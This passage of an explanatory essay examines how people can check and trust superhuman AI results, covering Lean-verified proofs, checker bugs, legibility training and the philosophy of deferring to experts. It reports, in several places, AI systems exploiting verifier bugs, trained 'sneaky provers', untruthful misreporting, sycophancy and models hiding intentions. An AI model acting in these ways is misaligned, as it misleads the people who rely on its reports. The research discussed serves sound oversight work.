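Other theorem statements take far more reading to check. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit no general family. He thinks Axiom's proof is itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Most mistakes, such as leaving a group off the list, would have made the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. But a successful proof does not rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

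OpenAI's release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code neither states nor proves the paper's main result. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI didn't claim that Lean had checked the main results, but it described the code as going with the papers, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for that claim.

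### Checking that the code proves the statement

Compiling a very large proof takes a powerful computer. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling it. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the work until he saw it compile, so it gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people reported compiling Alpöge's code, and they all got the same exported proof. One group also compiled it in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, because code from an unknown source can do damage while it compiles.

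Code can compile and still prove a different statement from the one the theorem's name suggests. For example, an author could redefine "zeta function" somewhere in 17 million lines as a function that is never zero, which would make a theorem called the Riemann hypothesis trivially true. To rule this out, the communities wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using Mathlib alone, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Maier adds that his copy of the Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, and that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

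### Bugs in the checker

A bug in the kernel could let through a proof of something false, and in Lean anything follows from a contradiction. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted because of such a bug. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel was failing to check part of one kind of definition. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

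Lean users guard against such bugs by running several checkers written by different people. But a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted the Collatz disproof, because of an unrelated bug. The official kernel did not check one part of the proof, and that part contained an expression that the old nanoda would accept. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Even when two checkers have different weaknesses, a capable author can look for a proof that exploits both.

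Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, but he still thought that Lean needed a checker with a mathematical proof that it accepts only good proofs. He supervised Claude as it wrote one, called con-leche, and proved it consistent. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that this proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and that a bug in the compiler or runtime used to build con-leche could still make it go wrong. A companion checker in another programming language, con-ron, makes it unlikely that one such bug would affect both.

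Alpöge's proof passed Lean's own kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers. These checks are partly circular, because Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. The checkers that people wrote in other languages matter partly because they avoid this circularity. The checkers ran on an exported file containing only the finished proof, so malicious code in the original could not interfere with them.

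### What people still have to read or trust

A person who wants to rely on the Riemann hypothesis does not need to trust Alpöge or Claude. She does need to:

- read the formal statement, or trust the experts who compared it with the ordinary one;
- do the same for the definitions underneath it;
- accept Lean's axioms and rules of logic;
- trust that at least one of the checkers works properly, along with the compiler and hardware it ran on;
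- trust the people who ran the checks, unless she repeats them.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the postdoctoral researcher Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority", since he has not studied the proofs and convinced himself. Most people who believe such results are deferring, as he says, but to simple programs that many people have examined. Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, is far less capable than the AI system whose work it checks. Someone who defers to an AI's business plan has to trust the AI itself.

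### When the written and formal proofs differ

A formal proof can also mislead people about a written one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its proof showed that a solution to the equations can start out smooth and "blow up", or stop being smooth, within a finite time. OpenAI released a paper and a formal proof in Lean, and a reader could reasonably assume that Lean had checked the paper's argument.

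Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that it had not. They explain that an AI translating a written proof into Lean usually writes code based on the theorem and the written argument, then revises it until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. Nothing in this process tests whether the code still follows the written argument. If the argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding a different one.

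For example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 when *x* is 0, although the original expression is 1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result could have concluded that the original proof was sound.

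The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work are subtler. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives, using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5 because its proof in effect sums a cruder series, so the result is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version of a bound contains a quantity that is missing from the paper's version, and its proof uses a substantially different argument.

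Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. One extra derivative makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether fluids can blow up in this way, but it could matter to a mathematician who uses the paper's lemma in her own work, believing that Lean has checked it.

Mismatches also occur with older theorems. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) compared Anthropic's code with the papers it cites and found that some of their intermediate results differ. None of the differences he investigated revealed a mathematical error in the code or the papers. He used one AI agent to make each comparison and another to challenge it. Such comparisons may become routine, since GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to identify each of the Navier–Stokes mismatches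 described above, but a reader who can't confirm the results herself will again be deferring to an AI.

Alpöge's proof does not have this problem yet because there is no prose version that could differ from the Lean code. When someone writes one, Lean's check of the code will not cover it, so the explanation could contain mistakes even though the theorem is true.

### Placeholders and unproved assumptions

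Lean code can compile without containing a complete proof of anything important. In May 2026, AI disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians later rewrote the disproof for human readers. Some attempts to formalise it in Lean relied on empty placeholders, and others relied on unproved hypotheses.

Lean's placeholder is the word "sorry", which an author can write where a proof should go. Lean then continues as if the proof were there, so authors of a long project can check that the overall plan works before filling in the details. Lean gives a warning and records that the theorem depends on an unproved step, so placeholders are easy to find if anyone looks.

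An unproved hypothesis is harder to spot because it isn't an error. Suppose the difficult part of disproving a conjecture is proving a fact about certain number systems. An author can write a theorem of the form "if this fact holds, the conjecture is false", and Lean will check its proof completely and give no warning. The theorem may be useful, but the fact remains unproved. If the fact were false, the theorem would be worthless, since a false assumption implies anything. For example, Lean would accept a proof that if 1 = 2, then the Riemann hypothesis is false.

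To catch this, a reader has to check whether each assumption in the statement belongs there. In Alpöge's case, comparing the statement with Mathlib's served as that check, because an extra hypothesis would have made the two different. A new conjecture usually has no statement in Mathlib to compare against.

These mistakes do more harm when people build on one another's code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are optimistic about AI but warn that a large formalisation effort would probably do lasting damage if done poorly. If a library defines a concept slightly wrongly, every theorem that uses the definition will be about the wrong concept, even though its proof is correct.

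### Is a proof worth having if nobody understands it?

Long before AI could prove theorems, mathematicians argued over whether to accept a proof that no person had checked in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, too many to check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), objected that no mathematician had surveyed the whole proof. He thought accepting it meant letting something like an experiment into mathematics.

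Tymoczko imagined Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, proved so many results that his colleagues began to accept "Simon says" as a justification. He thought that relying on a computer took the same form, but was more respectable because there was evidence that computers are reliable. Mathematicians have not accepted the Riemann hypothesis on Claude's word, which would have made Claude a good candidate for Simon. The four-colour theorem now has a formal proof, so belief in it no longer depends on special-purpose programs that few people have studied.

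In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston raised an objection that better checking does not answer. He thought that most people who were unhappy with Appel and Haken's proof did not doubt the theorem but wanted to understand why it was true. As a young man, he had proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, in papers that others found hard to follow. Within a few years, mathematicians were leaving the field, though he thought plenty of interesting work remained. He came to believe that they had wanted understanding more than answers, and he later put much more effort into explaining his ideas.

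In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. A mathematician can in principle go through a traditional proof herself, so her reason to believe the theorem does not depend on anyone's testimony. The proof also contains ideas she can use elsewhere. A human reader cannot get such a reason or such ideas from seventeen million lines of uncommented code.

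Ordinary proofs fall short of this ideal too, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. Mathematicians rely on results from outside their fields, and their papers contain gaps and small mistakes. Few people, if any, had worked through the whole classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills well over 10,000 pages. Whether Alpöge's code counts as a proof depends partly on how "proof" is defined. As the terms are used here, mathematicians have verified the Riemann hypothesis but do not understand why it holds.

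Buzzard agrees about what is missing, telling The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Not knowing why makes it harder to judge how far the result extends. Alpöge proved a generalised hypothesis for the Dirichlet *L*-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function, but mathematicians conjecture the same thing for much broader families. Someone who understood the proof could probably say which steps would carry over to those families and which would fail. Hills includes applying an argument to a changed case among the abilities that define understanding, and Lean's check of the proof does not provide that ability.

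Others reply that certainty is worth having even before understanding. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, writes that people now know the Riemann hypothesis is true, even without the hows and whys. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis. All of these now hold unconditionally. Computers can also build on the result. Volunteers combined it with an existing formalisation to obtain a machine-checked proof of Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be.

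People can also use verification to decide which arguments are worth the effort of understanding. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also set out to prove the generalised hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Even though Masullo's draft was written for people to read, an expert could spend months on it without knowing whether it worked. Anyone who spends years studying Alpöge's argument at least knows that there is a correct proof to find.

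This is a good argument for checking first, but it doesn't show that understanding will follow. Terence Tao has called for mathematicians to give more credit for digesting proofs, but someone would have to fund that work even though an AI can produce the next theorem sooner. The proof may also turn out to be much simpler than it looks. Alpöge thinks most of what he released is probably unnecessary. Lean makes this easier to check, because anyone can delete a lemma and see whether the rest still compiles.

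### Claims with no formal statement

Lean can settle a question only after people agree on how to state it formally, which can be hard even in mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the general task is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Their theorem concerns the worst cases and doesn't establish how often ambiguity is a problem in ordinary papers. In the simplest cases, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, a competent reader can quickly compare the formal and informal statements.

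Business plans are much harder to state formally. Suppose an AI recommends opening twelve shops and claims that this will make the company stronger. Before Lean could check the claim, someone would have to define "stronger", choose a time period, and write down assumptions about how customers, rivals and interest rates will behave. Lean could then confirm that the conclusion followed from these assumptions, but not that people will buy the products. An AI trying to get the plan approved could also choose assumptions that made the proof easy.

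A claim that an AI model is safe raises the same difficulty. The model is a precise mathematical object, so people can sometimes prove narrow facts about it or the software around it. An engineer might prove that the program running the model can never write to files outside one folder. But there is no agreed formal definition of a harmful answer, and no complete description of who will use the model and what they will ask it to do. A proof that the model never gives instructions containing certain words would not rule out the same instructions in a paraphrase.

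Even a theorem with obvious practical importance leaves much of a decision open. A machine-checked result about lattice cryptography can establish how fast an attack runs, but a government still has to decide when to replace its systems and how much replacing them is worth. Executives and officials may benefit most from using proof assistants to check the few parts of an argument that can be stated precisely, so that people can spend their time on the assumptions.

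## Making superhuman results readable and teachable

A proof assistant can confirm an AI's result without helping anyone understand it. Developers can make results easier to understand by training models to write solutions that weaker readers can check, or to explain their work better. People can also study what a system has learned, or rewrite its results in terms they already know. Researchers have had some success with these approaches, mostly in mathematics and board games.

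### Training a model to be easy to check

*Legibility* is how easily a given audience can follow and check an output. Rewarding a model only for right answers can reduce its legibility. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school maths problems. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

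The researchers, who were then at OpenAI, tried to prevent this with a *prover-verifier game*, which has three roles:

- The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
- The sneaky prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
- The verifier, a much smaller model, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

One large model plays both provers, with the role set by its prompt. In each round, the researchers train a verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds, then train the provers against it. As the sneaky prover's errors become subtler, the verifier gets better training examples. The helpful prover gets the highest reward for writing solutions that even a strict verifier accepts.

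Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's. The contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. It surprised the researchers that training against a small AI verifier changed how well people could judge the solutions.

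The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*, and it can be worthwhile when someone reviews the answers. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 answers right, but its reviewer correctly judges only 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. She accepts 54 right answers and 4 wrong ones. A more legible model gets 80 right, and she correctly judges 90% of each kind, so she accepts 72 right answers and 2 wrong ones. If she accepted every answer unread, she would do better with the first model.

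The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause, but if they are right, developers will need stronger verifiers as their models improve.

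The researchers also needed to know the right answers, as in most experiments on training debaters. They hope a model trained to write legibly on problems with known answers would also write legibly on questions without an answer key, but they did not test this.

One proposal is to separate solving a problem from explaining the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) take this approach in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train one model purely for accuracy, then train a second to translate its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. The first model then doesn't have to trade accuracy for clarity. Developers also avoid training the first model's visible reasoning to look good, which Kirchner and colleagues feared might teach a model to hide its intentions. A reader who checks the translation can find out whether the solution works, but not how the first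 model reached it.

### Writing for a reader who has not seen the work

The online essay *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* argues that developers should make clear writing a safety goal in its own right. It divides failures of communication into inarticulacy and untruthfulness. An inarticulate model can't describe its work precisely in terms a person can follow. An untruthful model may exaggerate its results, neglect to look for information it needs, or misreport what it found to achieve some other goal.

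The essay's examples of inarticulacy come from coding agents. One referred to a "3-submission backtest budget" without explaining the phrase. Agents may also call a file "the report" and then "the document" in the next line, so a reader can't tell whether there are two files. A commenter describes a model that finished a program and changed the program's description from "currently only step 1" to "All 8 steps run", which is puzzling to anyone who never saw the old description.

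One possible cause is that developers often score a model's work with an AI judge that reads the whole session, so a message can score well even if it makes no sense to someone who hasn't read everything before it. Models also get much more practice writing for other models than for people. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest an easy experiment. Another commenter proposes showing the judge only a random fragment, so that the model has to write passages that make sense by themselves.

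The essay claims that better writing would delay the *handoff*, when people let AI systems do nearly all the work and make nearly all the decisions in some area. It predicts that handoff will happen when human oversight becomes the bottleneck. A manager who needs two hours to understand each of an agent's reports may stop reading them much sooner than one who needs ten minutes.

Clear writing would also make dishonesty easier to identify. An agent might produce 50 misleading reports, 45 because it wrote badly and 5 because it was untruthful. If training eliminated 40 of the badly written ones, half of the remaining misleading reports would be untruthful, up from a tenth, so each one would be more worth investigating.

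But the same skill could make an AI more persuasive, as the essay acknowledges, and AI already persuades people better than expert humans do. One commenter adds that a test of clarity can't distinguish a clear truth from a clear falsehood. If the truth is unwelcome, training may even favour the falsehood because readers accept it more easily. Developers could reduce this risk by scoring writing on whether readers can tell true reports from false ones. Another model would write the false reports and make them as convincing as possible. Kirchner and colleagues did something close to this, but the method again requires someone to know which reports are true.

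Another commenter doubts that developers can use weak models as stand-ins for human readers, because weak models misunderstand things differently from people who lack context. Kirchner and colleagues' results are some evidence against this. But they used short maths problems, which contain everything a reader needs, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether a weak model would notice missing context.

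Writing can also be too smooth. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that AI-written proofs are often long on trivial steps and short on the most interesting ones. He expects this to improve, but worries that heavy polishing will make hard and easy steps look alike. Readers of a human proof can tell where to slow down from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. As a young mathematician, Tao filled a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through it.

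Some of that effort is probably unavoidable. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) describes research in which expert readers test a proof's claims on examples, while novices tend to reason only in the abstract. But an author can make readers slow down without writing badly. For example, an AI could identify the steps that took it the most attempts and give readers an exercise on each.

An AI's argument can remain unfamiliar even when it is written more clearly. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares which results AI and human proofs cite for the theorems in Euclid's *Elements*. The AI's proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and they were more likely to differ from the human proofs on theorems associated with more complex proofs. Readers may therefore need to learn new ways of thinking as well as new words.

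### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became far better than any human at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in its network that were new to strong players, and to teach them to grandmasters.

They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations. To find one, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched for a simple direction that separated the two. Many directions found this way could be useless to a student, so they applied two filters:

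1. **Teachability.** They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it then chose the same moves as the full version in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. **Novelty.** They compared how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from human games could reproduce each remaining concept, and kept those that fitted AlphaZero's games better. This removed a further 27.1%.

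Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. Some of the rest may have been meaningless, while others may have been real knowledge that a student can't learn from examples. The study therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge may be teachable, but not that most of it is.

Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Gukesh Dommaraju, who won the title in 2024. They solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new puzzles.

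But each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles in each phase. A player who solves half of such puzzles on average, and learns nothing between two sets of 12, will still see her score change by three or more puzzles about three times in ten. If each grandmaster had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. A larger study could compare players taught new concepts with players who spent the same time on ordinary puzzles. It would also need to test less expert players, since grandmasters already know nearly all the chess concepts a new one might build on.

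Other evidence suggests that the most useful parts of a chess network may be the hardest to teach to people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a grandmaster-level chess model. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its superior play, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

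### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from many more people. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and from 2017 players could study with a free program of similar design. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Choi and colleagues found the quality of players' moves, which had been fairly stable, rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by about two points in less than two years, then levelled off. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

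A natural experiment by Shin and colleagues suggests that the programs caused the improvement. Korean players serving in the army had no access to them and did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

Players may have improved by copying the programs' moves without understanding them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a strong program. But *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that human openings became much more innovative, and Shin and colleagues found that more novel play went with better decisions. Players may have adapted ideas they understood, but they may also have memorised novel moves from the programs. Researchers could learn more by testing players on positions that look familiar but need a different response.

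Even with good teachers, human Go players stayed far behind the AI. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, had an Elo rating of 5,185, and no human has exceeded 3,900. By the Elo formula, the best human would win at most about one game in 1,600 against it. People can therefore learn a lot from a superhuman system and still be unable to judge most of its choices.

### Rewriting the unit-distance disproof

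An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns points one unit apart. Nine mathematicians published an explanation of the disproof in May 2026.

To place *n* points so that as many pairs as possible are one unit apart, Erdős used a square grid. A point in a grid has four neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If you shrink the grid until that distance becomes 1, every point far enough from the edge has 12 neighbours one unit away. Larger grids contain distances that give each point even more neighbours, but the number of neighbours grows very slowly with *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any ε above 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*¹⁺ᵋ once *n* is large enough. The model disproved this by showing that for some fixed ε above 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many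 points with at least *n*¹⁺ᵋ pairs.

Each grid point corresponds to a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes to find distances that occur often. The model instead kept a fixed set of primes and moved to larger and larger number systems, where those primes split into more factors. More factors produce more numbers of size exactly 1, and so more pairs of points one unit apart.

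In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked, simplified and slightly generalised the AI's argument. The model had used several primes and carefully calculated how many it could control at once, but Will Sawin realised that one was enough. The group also chose number systems that are easier to describe, and traced the main ideas to earlier work that the AI's paper had not properly cited. Their complete proof takes a few pages for someone with a semester or two of graduate number theory. Victor Wang, another member of the group, thinks people might have been less willing to check the details if the proof had been longer.

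The group could also explain why experts had missed the idea. Sawin shows that generalising Erdős's method within any single number system gives the same bound Erdős got, so nothing suggests that larger systems will help. Sawin then tried to extend the new method to two related problems, including the unit-distance problem in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both. Knowing where an argument stops working is good evidence of understanding it, because it requires applying the argument to a changed case.

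People also improved the result. The version in the group's paper gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so *n* would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before *n*¹⁺ᵋ was twice as large as *n*. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that Sawin later raised the exponent to 1.014114, for which a 22-digit *n* is enough.

Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. The first hint here might be to look for a counterexample, and he suspects the complete series would be fairly short. Another of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, believes the same experts could have found the counterexample if they had spent similar time looking. People may therefore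 find this proof much easier to digest than the 17 million lines of code that prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### Giving credit for digestion

Tao argues that mathematicians should give less credit for being the first to prove a theorem and more for helping others absorb it. He describes five stages in solving a problem: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. These stages used to go together closely enough that rewarding the first also produced the others. AI speeds up the first two much more than the last two, so unread proofs pile up.

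Tao writes that a website that collects Erdős's problems already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert has offered to check and vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to.

Tao suggests, as a rule of thumb, that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that nobody can properly explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has checked it. Following this rule strictly would hold back useful theorems, because people can use a verified theorem before anyone understands its proof. A journal could instead publish such a proof and label it as not yet explained. The talk would also need to end with hard questions, since an author could memorise a good explanation that an AI had written.

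### Whether people can keep up

People could not give every AI result the attention that the unit-distance proof received. Having nine mathematicians spend a week on each of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 would take about 6,500 person-weeks, or roughly 140 years of one person's work. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) expects libraries of machine-checked mathematics to grow faster than anyone can read them, and finds it unclear in what sense mathematicians would know a theorem that none of them had read.

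AI could also speed up digestion by shortening proofs, finding earlier work and tutoring readers. But Tao observes that AI agents rarely reorganise their proofs on their own in ways that would make them readable. He also thinks the last stage, in which a field settles on the right version of a theory, depends on slow agreement among many people. A good theory can explain a hundred results at once, so people don't need to digest every result AI produces. Finding that theory takes time, though, and Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas secret, which would slow digestion further.

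A scientific result can be useful even if nobody understands it. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people take although researchers don't fully understand how it works. But people studied metformin through a long series of experiments and trials. Carter worries that AI discoveries could be lost in a mass of output that no institution can interpret or act on, and calls for systems designed to explain findings rather than make them.

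People will therefore have to choose which results to study before they understand them. The choice is easy for a famous problem, because mathematicians already know why they want the answer. But when a theorem is about concepts that an AI recently invented, they may have to ask an AI whether the theorem is important, and so defer to the AI about what is worth understanding.

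## Good and bad grounds for deferring to an expert one cannot follow

Patients, jurors and scientists often trust someone more capable and act on claims they can't assess themselves. Philosophers have long asked when this is reasonable, and most answers assume that the expert is a person with colleagues of similar ability. No human matches the ability of a superhuman AI system, so some of the usual grounds for trust weaken or disappear.

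### Believing without the evidence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, says he believes relativity is correct although he can't read the mathematics that supports it, and argues that his belief is still rational. A layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim, for instance by learning that the expert carried out a long and relevant inquiry. People who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with worse beliefs, because nobody has time to investigate more than a small part of what they believe.

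On this view, a rational layperson sometimes shouldn't make up her own mind. She can raise an objection, but she has to let the expert decide whether it is good, even if it still seems good to her afterwards. She may refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or giving in to pressure from colleagues. If the best experts disagree, she should suspend belief where she can.

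Hardwig also claims that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes this, and the objection seems right. If a doctor who is nearly always correct says a mole is harmless, her patient has evidence that it is. But someone must have examined the mole, because a chain of people trusting one another is sound only if it ends with someone who has the underlying evidence.

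Scientists depend on such chains too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors that reported 47 events involving charmed particles. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. He concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

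The physicists could at least check one another, so a careless or biased colleague risked being exposed by people who understood the same techniques. If an AI did the whole analysis, the chain of trust might end with the AI, with no person able to check its work as a peer.

### What a novice can go on

Hardwig thought that a layperson could spot only the more obvious frauds. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is somewhat more hopeful. He imagines a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree, and who can't become an expert before she must decide. She may be able to use:

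1. the arguments that the experts present;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. other experts' assessments of the two, including formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Someone using a superhuman AI may have only one expert to consult, but the same evidence bears on whether to follow it.

### Arguments

A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises. *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, a Cambridge dissertation (2022), gives the example of a doctor who explains how she chose the doses and timings of a cancer treatment. The explanation may be excellent, but the patient would need medical training to see that it supports the treatment.

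Goldman suggests that a novice can learn something from how two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other has no answers, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies may also be a sign of knowledge, though he warns that practised debaters and coached witnesses can give such replies without that knowledge.

AI systems reply quickly and fluently whether or not they are right. Lack and colleagues cite research suggesting that an apparent explanation can make people trust an AI even when the explanation's content is random. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in Cambridge's repository, argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that such systems may not be reliably truthful.

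Being convinced by an AI is weaker evidence that a claim is true the better the AI is at persuading people of false claims. Suppose a mediocre arguer convinces a listener of 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If she starts out undecided and is convinced, she should think the claim 86% likely to be true. If a brilliant arguer convinces her of 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, she should think it only 51% likely. Hearing an opposing AI can make her conviction better evidence, but many people in the debate experiments were still wrong afterwards.

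### Agreement and credentials

Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A thousand followers who agree with the guru add no evidence beyond his own opinion, even if he is usually right.

He uses probability theory to show when a second opinion counts. Suppose that expert X believes a claim, and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement adds support only if

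*P*(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) > *P*(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false).

Suppose each of two experts accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. One expert's acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 9. If the second judges independently, agreement from both multiplies the odds by 81. If the second copies the first, the multiplier stays at 9. It also stays at 9 if the second accepts 80% of the true claims the first accepts and 80% of the false ones.

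Copies of one AI model resemble a guru's followers, whose agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes, which is a particular danger when AI systems review AI-written safety research. A human expert who endorses a result because a superhuman AI produced it also adds no evidence.

But a second judge does not have to be as capable as the first. An engineer who cannot follow an AI's bridge design can still build a scale model and load it until it breaks. She would be less likely to approve a bad design than a good one, so her approval is evidence. Lean's kernel provides the same kind of support for an AI's proof.

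Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered methods and facts that the examiners already accept. A medical board could use an exam to establish that an AI knows everything in the syllabus, but not whether the AI is right when it departs from the syllabus, which is when its superhuman ability would matter most.

Goldman adds that novices can reasonably extend some trust to people whom proven experts have trained. But users have reason to want fresh tests of each new version of an AI model, rather than relying on its predecessor's reputation. Developers may change the training between versions, and an update can make a model worse, as happened when OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made it overly flattering.

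### Interests

A novice can often find out what an expert stands to gain. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may exist because companies chose to fund studies of their more promising drugs, but a reader would still be wise to check who funded a report.

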